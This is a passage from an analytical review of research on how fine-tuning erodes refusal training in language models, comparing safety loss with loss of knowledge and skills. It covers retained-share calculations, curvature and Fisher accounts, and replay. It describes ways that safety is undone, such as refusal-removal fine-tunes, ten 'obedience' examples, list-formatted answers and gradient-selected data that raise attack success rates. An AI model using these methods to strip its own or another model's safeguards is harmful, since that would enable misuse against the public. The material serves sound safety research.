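Both of those studies trained their own models. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had fine-tuned and shared on Hugging Face. They mainly wanted to build a patch that restores refusals without retraining. To find out how much the models had lost first, they compared each one with the official post-trained release of the same family (the "instruct" model), using 15 benchmarks grouped into four scores from 0 to 100.

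The safety score is the share of ordinary harmful requests, jailbreaks and similar attacks that a model does not comply with. The cyber score is the same measure for requests for help with hacking. The excessive-refusal score is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that a model answers, so a fall means it refuses more of them. General ability is the average of MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the average change from the instruct model, in points.

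| Family | Models tested | Safety | Cyber | Excessive refusal | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

General ability fell by at least 8 points in every family. This was the largest loss in every family except Qwen3-1.7B, where the models became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Safety fell in two families and rose in two.

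These averages mix models with different training histories. One of the eight "fine-tuned" Llama-3.2-1B models is the pretrained model, which never had the instruct model's post-training. Two others, Aegis-SFT-DPO and a coding model called code-instruct, probably started from that pretrained model too. In one matrix that Han and Takahashi measured, both models' weights differ from the instruct model's by 18.3 percent, the same as the pretrained model's. The other five differ by 0.9 to 3.8 percent. The pretrained model and Aegis account for about four fifths of the Llama-3.2-1B family's total safety loss, so most of that loss probably comes from models that never had the instruct model's safety training and could not have forgotten it.

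Other models were fine-tuned to remove refusals, filter content or shift political answers, or were trained on harmful dialogue. Excluding all of these leaves eight models whose stated purpose was ordinary.

| Model | Purpose | Safety | Excessive refusal | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APIGen (Llama 1B) | Calling software tools | −1.1 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (Llama 1B) | Calling software tools | −5.7 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
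| Vikhr (Llama 1B) | General instructions | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| CyberXP (Llama 1B) | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen 1.7B) | Programming | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software tools | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| LeetCoder (Llama 8B) | Programming | −13.3 | +9.2 | −12.9 |
| CodeForged (Qwen 27B) | Programming, after pruning | −4.1 | −2.2 | −20.9 |

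This sorting relies on the publishers' descriptions of their models, and the training data could contain refusals or harmful material that they didn't mention. APIGen's description refers to safety training, for example. Part of CodeForged's network was removed before retraining, so fine-tuning may not have caused all of its loss.

In seven of the eight models, general ability worsened by more points than safety did. The exception is LeetCoder, where safety worsened more, though the gap was less than half a point. LeetCoder also became more willing to answer harmless requests, as expected if it had become more compliant in general. Qwen3-1.7B-FC appeared to become safer, but its score on harmless requests fell by 30 points, so it was probably refusing more requests of every kind.

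For the four Llama 1B models, the pretrained model provides a measured floor for both scores, which most studies lack. It scored 17.5 points below the instruct model on safety and 13.5 below on general ability. On average, the four fine-tuned models lost 0.6 points of safety and 9.0 of general ability. Their retained share of the instruct model's gains over the pretrained model was therefore 0.96 for safety and 0.33 for general ability, and safety held up better in all four.

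### Problems with the scores

"General ability" is a misleading name for what the survey measured in the smallest models. The Llama 1B instruct model scored 16.9 out of 100 and the pretrained model about 3, although guessing would score 25 percent on MMLU. Scores that low suggest that many replies gave no usable answer, though the models may also know little. Han and Takahashi call the score a weak measure of side effects at this size. Fine-tuning may therefore have mostly reduced the models' ability to answer a question in the requested form, as it may have in the 2023 experiment, where puzzle scores were also below chance. That ability is still reasonable to compare with refusal, since post-training supplies both.

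A more serious problem is that the safety test may miss lost refusals. Two models in the survey were small Llama models modified in an attempt to remove their refusals. A sensitive test should have given them much lower safety scores, but the 1B model lost only 1.9 points and the 8B model gained 3.8. The removal may have failed in the 1B model, which still refused in a sample reply printed in the paper. But the system prompt may also have hidden the damage. It told every model to politely refuse unsafe requests, and a model that has lost its trained refusals may still follow that instruction.

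Errors in judging add to the uncertainty, and they can make safety look worse as well as better. For HarmBench, one of the safety tests, the judges were told to count a reply as harmful unless it clearly refused, so rambling nonsense could count against a model. They also labelled a reply from Vikhr as harmful even though it began with an apology and a refusal.

Three language models each voted for one of two labels on every reply. On about 276,000 replies from the patched models, they were unanimous 22.4 percent of the time, less than the 25 percent expected from random guessing. A separate AI judge agreed with the majority on 79 percent of a sample from HarmBench and 95 percent of a sample from MMLU, so the labels on those tests are better than the rate of unanimity suggests. On one of the cyber tests, the judge agreed only 53 percent of the time, so changes in the cyber score deserve little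 weight.

### What finished models can reveal about speed

A survey of released models measures each one only at the end of its training. The developers used different data, learning rates and numbers of steps, and often didn't publish these details, so the size of a drop in a skill gives little direct evidence of how quickly it happened.

The change in the weights, taken as a rough measure of how much training each model received, does not explain the difference in safety loss. In the matrix that Han and Takahashi measured, LeetCoder's weights changed by 0.2 percent and CyberXP's by 3.8 percent, yet LeetCoder lost 13.3 points of safety and CyberXP lost 2.0. A single matrix may be a poor guide to the whole network, and the two models also differ in size and training data.

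The choice of models also limits the survey. Han and Takahashi started with 2,688 descendants of four small models, filtered them by how well they were documented, and hand-picked a small, varied set. Averages over that set don't estimate how often fine-tuning damages safety among public models in general.

A finished model can still provide some evidence of which skill started to fall first when one has collapsed and another is intact. If skills never recover once they fall, the collapsed skill must have started to fall first. On that assumption, APIGen's ability to answer test questions started to fall before its refusals did, and so did arithmetic in the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 models. But the central-bank scores fell to zero and then recovered, so a skill that looks intact at the end may also have fallen earlier.

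## An experiment that reverses the order of safety and skill training

The comparisons so far were between refusals and skills that the models had learned at other times and from different amounts of data. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed that difference by training a model on both safety and skills themselves. They started with the pretrained version of Llama-2 7B and trained it on a safety task, then a skill task. They repeated the experiment in the opposite order and measured how much the model's performance on the first task dropped as it learned the second.

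Each of three safety tasks was paired with each of three skill tasks, making nine pairs. Each task had 2,261 examples, and training ran for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. One table in the paper lists other dataset sizes, including 6,306 examples for SaFeRDialogues, but the fixed number of steps limits how much this discrepancy could affect the results.

| Task | Type | What the model has to do | Answer options |
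| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxiGenQA | Safety | Say whether a statement is toxic | 2 |
| BBQ | Safety | Answer questions that invite a stereotype | 3 |
| SaFeRDialogues | Safety | Reply gracefully when told it said something offensive | Free text |
| ARC | Skill | Answer school science questions | 4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Skill | Answer common-sense questions | 5 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Skill | Answer yes-or-no common-sense questions | 2 |

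### What the reversal controls for

The experiment uses both orders, so each task is trained first once. Both tasks get the same number of training steps, followed by 100 steps of training on something else. If earlier training simply fades, the losses should be similar in the two orders.

Even with the order reversed, the two are tested differently, because safety is always followed by skill training and the skill by safety training. If the skill tasks change the weights more, safety will degrade more even if it is no more fragile. Training on two skill tasks in sequence, and on two safety tasks in sequence, would help separate the effect of fragility from that of larger weight changes.

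### The nine pairs

The safety task lost more than the other task in all nine pairs, though the losses ranged from under 1 point to 47. The largest came when the model was trained on BBQ and then on CommonsenseQA, which lowered BBQ accuracy by 46.85 points. In the reverse order, CommonsenseQA lost 16.87 points.

A one-point drop doesn't represent the same loss on BBQ and CommonsenseQA, because guessing earns a different score on each. BBQ fell 46.85 points to about 51 percent, so it must have started near 98. Its relative forgetting, the drop divided by the starting score, is 48 percent. Guessing scores 33 percent on BBQ, so the model lost about 73 percent of its score above chance, a retained share of 0.27. Guessing scores 20 percent on CommonsenseQA, so its drop of 16.87 points would be an equally large loss only if the model had started at about 43 percent. A model of this size should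 score well above that after training on the task, so the loss on BBQ is probably still proportionally larger after correcting for guessing.

In the pairing of BBQ with CommonsenseQA 2.0, the skill lost more than safety by retained share. CommonsenseQA 2.0 is a yes-or-no test, so guessing scores 50 percent, and a model that falls from 70 to 60 percent has lost half of its ability above chance. The same 10 points would be less than a sixth of BBQ's range above chance. Safety therefore lost more in all nine comparisons when measured in points, but not when measured by retained share, which makes different tests comparable.

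The biggest safety loss in the experiment, on BBQ, may have come from the model forgetting to choose "unknown" when a passage doesn't contain the answer. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) groups its questions in sets of four, and half of each set can't be answered from the passage. For example, one passage mentions a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club, and the question asks who was forgetful. The correct choice is "unknown" or an equivalent. A model that got every answerable question right but never chose "unknown" would score 50 percent on the full benchmark, close to the 51 percent that Ung and colleagues found. CommonsenseQA questions always have a definite answer, so training on them rewards picking one. Separate scores for the answerable and unanswerable questions would show whether this explanation is right.

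Ung and colleagues also found that, within the safety tasks, models forgot more safety information about certain social groups than about others, which they call biased forgetting.

### How far the tasks resemble safety training

None of the three safety tasks teaches a model to decline a harmful request. Two are multiple-choice tests. The third, *SaFeRDialogues* (2021), trains a model to acknowledge criticism of an unsafe remark and steer the conversation back to civility. It is the only one that requires a written reply, as refusing a request does, and performance on it fell only slightly.

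The test format may also have helped the skills hold up, because the later safety tasks rehearsed part of them. Llama-2 had presumably learned a good deal of science and common sense in pretraining, so much of what the skill tasks taught may have been how to choose among listed options. ToxiGenQA and BBQ also give practice in this, whereas the skill tasks give none in recognising toxic statements or choosing "unknown".

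A shared format may not protect a task, however. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that forgetting is most severe when two tasks are moderately similar. BBQ and CommonsenseQA have similar formats but reward different answers when there is little evidence, so their similarity might be the kind that worsens forgetting.

The experiment is also limited by its starting model, which had no post-training. Any safety the model lost was something it had just learned in a short run. Developers train refusals into chat models with more varied data and often with several methods, and those refusals may be more or less durable than the safety learned from 100 steps of BBQ.

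### The curvature account

Ung and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss around the weights that the first task produces. Training minimises the loss, which is low when the model does the task well. In a sharp minimum, the loss rises steeply as the weights move away, so a small change to the weights harms performance on the first task much more than it would in a flat minimum.

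The formula comes from Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*. Let L₁ be the loss on the first task, w₁ the weights after learning it, w₂ the weights after the second task, and Δw = w₂ − w₁. Near w₁, a second-order approximation gives

L₁(w₂) ≈ L₁(w₁) + ∇L₁(w₁)ᵀΔw + ½ ΔwᵀHΔw

Here ∇L₁ is the slope and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes in every direction. At a minimum the slope is zero and the middle term disappears. The last term is largest when Δw points in the direction of steepest curvature, whose value is the top eigenvalue of H, written λ. That leaves

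L₁(w₂) − L₁(w₁) ≲ ½ λ‖Δw‖²

With a weight change of length 0.1, the loss can rise by at most 0.25 if the top eigenvalue is 50, and by at most 1 if it is 200. Doubling the length of the change quadruples the limit.

The factor λ depends on the first task, and Δw depends on the second. Mirzadeh and colleagues varied the training settings for each task separately in a small network that learned two versions of a handwritten-digit task. When both tasks used settings that favour flat minima, forgetting was 1.6. It rose to 4.8 when only the second task lacked those settings, 12.5 when only the first did, and 19.4 when both did. The first task's settings had a larger effect, but the second task's also contributed, so skill training could still partly explain the safety losses in the nine pairs.

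This also makes the learning rate hard to choose. A high rate on the first task tends to lead to a flatter minimum, but a high rate on the second moves the weights further from it. Mirzadeh and colleagues recommend starting high and lowering the rate from task to task.

Ung and colleagues found that two of their three safety tasks ended in sharper minima, and that curvature fitted the amount of forgetting well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This is encouraging for the account, but the experiment has only six tasks, and one extreme case such as BBQ could produce much of the fit. The third safety task is also a problem for the account, because it did not end in a sharper minimum yet still lost more points than the skill in all three of its pairs.

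The formula has weaknesses too. It assumes that training on the first task reached a minimum, which 100 steps may not achieve. A model with billions of weights also has so many directions to move in that Δw is unlikely to line up with the steepest one, so the real loss can be far below the limit.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by changing the curvature. They gave a model with one billion weights a final stretch of pretraining that favours flat minima, then fine-tuned it on mathematics. It forgot 31 percent less than a model pretrained the standard way. In smaller models, the flatter pretraining lowered the curvature along the direction that fine-tuning took. The quadratic estimate usually overstated the damage, especially at high fine-tuning learning rates. These results are good evidence that curvature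 causes forgetting, but they concern general abilities from pretraining and don't show whether curvature is higher for safety than for other skills.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of three models to see when scores collapsed. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, safety tolerated as much noise as basic language ability did, while coding scores collapsed with less. In a Mistral model, safety was clearly more fragile. Random noise is a mild test, since Qwen's scores fell sooner when Chen and colleagues moved its weights in the direction of Alpaca training. Even so, the results count against a general rule that safety training ends in sharper minima. Guo and colleagues later measured a related quantity, Fisher curvature, for refusals.

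### Actual refusals in six task orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, extended this work to refusals in chat models. They used LoRA to train each model on three of the eight *TRACE* tasks (Python code, German news and school science) in all six possible orders. The table gives averages over the six orders. "Over-refusal" is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model declined.

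| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 72.4% | 12.3% |

ASR rose in every order. This strengthens the suspicion that the 2023 *TRACE* comparison missed a loss when it found safety almost unchanged after all eight tasks, although the two experiments also used different models and training methods. The fall in over-refusal shows that Llama became less likely to refuse requests in general, and many of the refusals it lost were ones users would not have wanted.

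Task order made a large difference. Training on science questions first raised Llama's ASR only to 10.4 percent, but the final ASR was 43.3 and 52.1 percent in the two orders where science questions came last.

Meanwhile, the skills hardly declined. On the two tasks that did not come last, scores ended at most 2.3 points below their peak on average. Three tasks followed the refusal training and only one or two followed each of these skills, but that can't account for the gap, because a single task raised ASR by 5 to 25 points. A more serious objection is that the refusals were always trained first. The models' developers had trained them with their own data and methods, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado taught each skill with 5,000 new examples. Ung and colleagues' design removes this mismatch, but neither team trained refusals and a skill in both orders.

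### Replay

Ung and colleagues also tested replay and found that as little as 5 percent of the first task's data, about 113 examples, helped the model recover. Because so few examples helped, the later training probably had not erased what the model learned from the first task.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, studied such cases using invented biographies, so that they knew exactly what their model had learned and when. Accuracy on questions about the first group of people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps of training on a second group. They then retrained the model on questions about half of the first group, and accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100 percent. This could not have happened if the model had lost the facts, so it had lost the ability to use them to answer the questions.

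They report a similar recovery for refusals. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it completely obedient cut its safety score from 100 percent to zero, and fine-tuning it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99 percent. The obedience examples were meant to weaken safety, so they were not harmless data in the usual sense. This recovery is also harder to interpret than the one with biographies, because the ten refusals might have restored the old behaviour or taught the model to refuse anew.

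Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results show how different those two outcomes can be. They mixed 500 examples into each task, 350 of them refusals of harmful requests and 150 helpful replies to harmless ones. Training Mistral directly on these replies amounted to new safety training, as its average ASR over three task orders fell from 52.1 to 1.0 percent and over-refusal rose from 13.0 to 66.4 percent. When they instead trained it to match the original model's output probabilities on the same examples, ASR was 46.7 percent and over-refusal 18.1 percent, both fairly close to their starting values.

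Replay also outperformed a method based on curvature. *Unforgotten Safety* reports an ASR of 66.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning of a Llama-2 model on school mathematics. Elastic weight consolidation uses Fisher information to find the weights that matter most to earlier training, then resists changes to them. It reduced the ASR only to 44.8 percent, while two methods that replay earlier examples kept it below 2 percent. If movement in a few sharp directions were the main cause of the loss of safety, protecting the important weights should have helped more, although the method only roughly estimates which weights those are.

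## One hundred harmless examples: refusals and knowledge measured in the same models

Safety can erode after much less training than a sequence of three tasks. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on as few as 100 harmless examples, which took 25 steps. Both models lost most of their refusals but kept most of their measured knowledge. After 5,000 examples, however, Llama scored close to chance on MMLU, so by that test it had kept less of its knowledge than of its safety.

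### Collapse within 25 steps

Guo and colleagues used three versions of each model. One was the developer's release, and the other two had extra safety training on 256 examples (Align-256) or about 10,000 (Align-10k). The larger set paired harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. The extra training ran for five epochs in batches of 20, which took about 65 steps for Align-256 and 2,500 for Align-10k. Afterward, both versions had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero on HEx-PHI.

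They fine-tuned each version on 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples and averaged the results over two random seeds. The learning rate was 0.00005 for full fine-tuning and 0.0002 for LoRA. The LoRA runs used batches of 32 and took 20 steps for 100 examples and 785 for 5,000. These are the results of full fine-tuning on Alpaca, in percent.

| Model version | ASR before | ASR after 100 | ASR after 5,000 | MMLU before | MMLU after 100 | MMLU after 5,000 |
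| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, original | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, Align-256 | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama, Align-10k | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen, original | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, Align-256 | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 74.0 | 70.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen, Align-10k | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 73.7 | 68.7 | 48.5 |

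A hundred examples from Dolly did similar damage, raising the original Llama's ASR to 66.9 percent and the original Qwen's to 73.6 percent. Extra safety training gave little protection. Align-256 became more harmful than the original release in both families, and 25 steps of training on Alpaca undid most of what Llama had learned from 2,500 steps of training on refusals. Guo and colleagues also trained a Llama version with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another rather than to imitate a single correct one. Its ASR rose from zero to 67.0 percent after 100 examples and 67.9 percent after 5,000.

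### The retained shares

With a floor of 25 percent for MMLU and zero for refusal, the retained shares for the original Llama after 100 examples are:

Safety: (100 − 75.4) / (100 − 6.2) = 24.6 / 93.8 = 0.26

MMLU: (55.0 − 25) / (68.6 − 25) = 30.0 / 43.6 = 0.69

After 5,000 examples they are:

Safety: (100 − 71.2) / (100 − 6.2) = 28.8 / 93.8 = 0.31

MMLU: (28.0 − 25) / (68.6 − 25) = 3.0 / 43.6 = 0.07

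The same calculation gives the figures below for the original releases. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions and also has a floor of 25 percent.

| Model and method | Examples | Safety | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, full | 100 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Llama, full | 5,000 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Llama, LoRA | 100 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Llama, LoRA | 5,000 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
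| Qwen, full | 100 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, full | 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 100 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The reversal after 5,000 examples appears on MMLU in all three Llama versions, but not on ARC-Easy or in Qwen. Even where it appears, refusals fell first. Llama's ASR was already as high after 25 steps as after 1,250, so refusals had stopped falling by then. The MMLU score still had a large drop ahead, and eventually fell further than refusals had.

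The small improvement in safety between 100 and 5,000 examples is doubtful. Llama's MMLU score was near chance, so the model may also have become worse at answering harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggested the same explanation for their longer runs in 2023.

Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 examples left refusals and knowledge intact in both original releases, so those runs don't show which is more fragile. In the Llama versions with extra safety training, refusals began to fail before MMLU showed any loss of knowledge. After 20 LoRA steps, ASR had risen from zero to 24.5 percent in Align-256 and 11.0 percent in Align-10k, while both models' MMLU scores were slightly higher than before.

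Qwen showed much the same pattern when Guo and colleagues used adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM). This method computes each update at nearby weights where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flat regions of the loss. After 100 examples, ASR was 32.7 percent, which gives a retained share of 0.73, while Qwen kept 98 percent of its above-chance MMLU score.

With LoRA and 5,000 examples, knowledge held up better than safety in five of the six model versions. The exception was the original Qwen, where the difference was too small to matter. Its ASR rose from 7.3 to 9.1 percent, or about six more harmful replies out of 330.

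### What a model without safety training would refuse

Setting the floor at zero assumes that a model with no safety training would give a harmful answer to every harmful request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, ran HEx-PHI on models that had only been pretrained. Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the requests and Gemma-7B to 85.4 percent, which would put the floor at 31.4 percent for Llama and 14.6 percent for Gemma. The floor could be even higher, since *Base LLMs refuse too*, a research post, reports that pretrained models refused 48 percent of harmful requests and only 3 percent of harmless ones.

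The choice of floor changes the retained share of safety after full fine-tuning as follows, with MMLU for comparison.

| Floor for refusal | Llama, 100 | Llama, 5,000 | Qwen, 100 | Qwen, 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 14.6% (Gemma-7B) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 31.4% (Llama-2-7B) | −0.11 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| MMLU | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

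Raising the floor makes the loss of safety look worse, so it can't change the ranking after 100 examples. After 5,000, Llama keeps more of its safety than of its MMLU score only if the floor is below about 24 percent, which means that a Llama without safety training would answer more than about 76 percent of the requests harmfully. That is plausible, because Align-256 reached a harmful-answer rate of 85.7 percent after 100 examples, under the same judge.

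The negative figures are weak evidence that fine-tuning made Llama more compliant than a pretrained model. The gap is 7 points, and the 31.4 percent comes from an older Llama and a different judge, GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o mini. If the effect is real, forgetting alone could hardly explain it, since a model that lost all its post-training would only return to its pretrained behaviour. Llama would also have had to learn to comply.

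Using the higher floors doesn't improve the results for safety in the LoRA runs either. A floor of 31.4 percent lowers Llama's retained share after 5,000 examples from 0.59 to 0.38. Qwen's share drops only from 0.98 to 0.97, because it had lost so little.

### Skills taught after release

Because exam knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, Guo and colleagues also taught the released models two more skills, answering multiple-choice science questions (SciQ) and answering questions about news articles (MUSE-News). They then fine-tuned the models on the same number of Alpaca examples. The MUSE-News score measures how much a written answer overlaps with the reference answer.

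| Skill and model | Original release | After skill training | After 100 Alpaca examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ, Llama | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| SciQ, Qwen | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| MUSE-News, Llama | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| MUSE-News, Qwen | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

Llama kept 0.80 of its SciQ score above the 25 percent floor, and Qwen kept 0.93. On MUSE-News, where the floor is zero, Llama kept 0.86 of its score and Qwen kept 0.96. All four shares are far higher than those for safety. The paper's text gives the SciQ loss as about 10 percent, but Llama lost 13.5 points.

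These controls are weaker than they look because the skill training taught the models so little. It even lowered Llama's SciQ score. In three of the four cases, the final score was below the original release's, so Alpaca training had damaged an ability the model already had. Those cases can't show how well a newly taught skill lasts. Only Qwen on MUSE-News improved much, and it kept 5.8 of the 7.3 points it gained, or 79 percent.

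Two more safety tests allow a similar calculation for extra safety training. On StrongREJECT, the share of harmful prompts that the model resisted rose from 44.8 to 90.5 percent with the Align-10k training and fell to 47.0 percent after 100 harmless examples, so the model kept about 5 percent of its gain. On prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, its safety score rose from 16.0 to 64.2 and fell to 27.0, so it kept 23 percent. Qwen's 79 percent is a fairer comparison for these figures than MMLU is, since each measures what a late stage of training added. This comparison is the paper's best support for the view that safety is unusually fragile, though it includes only one non-safety skill in one model.

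In the controls, the models choose among given answers (MMLU, BoolQ, ARC-Easy and SciQ) or supply facts (MUSE-News). Guo and colleagues did not test conversational habits, such as whether the models still followed length limits, used a requested format or gave sensible confidence levels. So the results support the claim that refusals are more fragile than knowledge, but not that they are more fragile than other post-trained behaviours.

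### A harsh learning rate and a demanding test

Llama lost 13.6 points of MMLU in 25 steps of training on 100 ordinary instructions. A drop that large would count as catastrophic by the threshold that Joshi and colleagues set for an average over many tests. A likely reason is the learning rate of 0.00005, which was 2.5 times the 0.00002 used in the main 2023 experiments. In those experiments, the same increase roughly doubled harm. *LoX* (2025), a paper on making safety training more durable, also used 0.00002 for Alpaca, although it used 0.00005 for some other runs. Llama's refusals therefore collapsed under training that also damaged much else. Qwen is better evidence that safety is especially fragile, because it lost only 4.6 points of MMLU.

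Gentler training can leave refusals almost unchanged. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Llama release on 1,000 examples from a cleaned copy of Alpaca, using LoRA with a learning rate of 0.0001. After 300 steps, the model's average harmfulness on AdvBench was 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5, up from 1.01 before training. In a separate run with 100 ordinary examples and 250 steps, the average was 1.00. The number of steps was ten times that of Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning, but the learning rate was low for LoRA and the method changed only two kinds of weight matrix.

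The size of the collapse also depends on how researchers measure it. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that also fine-tuned on 100 random Alpaca examples, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as the later one. ASR rose to only 13.0 percent in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 25.9 percent in Llama-3-8B. The earlier experiment used AdvBench instead of HEx-PHI, and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-3.5 gave the reply the highest harmfulness score. If ASR had risen to only 25.9 percent in the later experiment, Llama would have kept 0.79 of its safety, more than the 0.69 it kept of its MMLU performance. The models and tests differ too much to say that the ranking would have flipped, but a stricter definition of harm could bring the losses in safety and knowledge much closer together.

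Chance also affects these results. The five runs behind the 13.0 percent figure had a standard deviation of 8.6 points. Guo and colleagues ran only two seeds per setting, which is enough to establish a jump from 6 to 75 percent but not to rank Align-256 against the original release with much confidence.

### Whether the choice of examples explains the loss

He and colleagues suspected that some harmless examples change the weights in similar ways to harmful ones. They computed each example's gradient, the direction of weight change that would make its answer more likely, and compared it with the gradients of harmful answers and of refusals. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on the 100 Alpaca examples closest to harmful answers and furthest from refusals raised its ASR to 66.5 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for the 100 examples at the other end of the ranking.

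Many of the damaging examples were lists or mathematics problems. Rewriting the answers to 100 randomly chosen instructions as lists raised the attack success rate from 13.0 to 55.5 percent. The content stayed harmless and roughly the same, so most of the increase came from the form of the answers. He et al. suggest that such data may teach a model to start with "1." where it would have started with an apology.

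Guo and colleagues found less protection from careful selection. When they ranked examples by similarity to harmful gradients, the least similar 100 still raised the original Llama's ASR to 52.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for a random 100. The figures for Align-256 were 54.2 and 83.0 percent. The paper's introduction calls the damage comparable, but the 29-point gap for Align-256 is too large for that description. With another selection method, the examples meant to be mild damaged Align-10k more than random ones. Conflict with particular examples seems to make the loss worse, but avoiding those examples doesn't prevent it.

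### The routing explanation

Guo and colleagues propose that a chat model recognises harmful requests in its middle layers and that safety training connects this recognition to a refusal near the output. They call this connection routing. In their account, harmless fine-tuning breaks the connection but leaves the recognition in place. Their evidence comes from the shape of the loss, readings of the model's internal state and transplants of that state between models.

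To study the shape of the loss, they used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. They took N = 100 prompts xᵢ, each with a target answer yᵢ. For each pair, they computed the gradient gᵢ of log π(yᵢ | xᵢ) with respect to one block of weights, and then combined the gradients:

F = (1/N) × Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The largest eigenvalue of F, called sharpness in the paper, is the average squared response in the most sensitive direction. The safety measurement used harmful requests from the Align-10k data as prompts and refusals as targets. The control used SciQ questions as prompts and correct answers as targets.

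In the baseline model, sensitivity was more concentrated for safety than for SciQ. The strongest direction accounted for 49.1 percent of the total over the top 64 directions for safety, compared with 27.1 percent for SciQ. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8 and 22.3 percent. If a behaviour depends mostly on a few directions, an update that happens to move along one of them can damage it badly.

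But repetitive wording could produce the same concentration. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Nearly identical openings will tend to produce gradients that point the same way, while answers to science questions have little in common. A harmless task with equally uniform answers would have been a better control.

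Extra safety training reduced sharpness about 100-fold across most layers. After 100 Alpaca examples, the middle layers became flatter still, but the last layers sharpened again. In the output matrix of the final layer's feed-forward block, sharpness rose 11.2-fold in the safety-trained model but only 1.2-fold in the SciQ-trained model. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the route to refusal fragile, while the route to knowledge stays stable.

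The sharpening may be a result of the collapse in refusals rather than its cause, because it was measured after the collapse. Under the curvature bound from the previous section, sharpness before fine-tuning matters most, and safety training had made that very low. Align-10k should therefore have been very hard to damage. Its ASR rose less than the original Llama's, but it still reached 59.6 percent in 25 steps.

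Guo and colleagues' choice of Fisher matrix raises a further doubt. A true Fisher matrix is computed from answers sampled from the model's own probabilities, but they used fixed target answers, which gives the empirical Fisher. This takes less computation, but *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the empirical Fisher doesn't generally measure curvature. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) also treats the two as different quantities.

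A toy case shows how much more the empirical Fisher can rise than the true curvature. Suppose a single number z controls the probability p that a model refuses, with p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss on a refusal is −log p, and its true curvature in z is p(1 − p). The empirical Fisher, with refusal as the fixed target, is (1 − p)². If fine-tuning cuts p from 0.99 to 0.20, the true curvature rises 16-fold, from 0.0099 to 0.16. The empirical Fisher rises 6,400-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.64, mostly because refusal has become unlikely.

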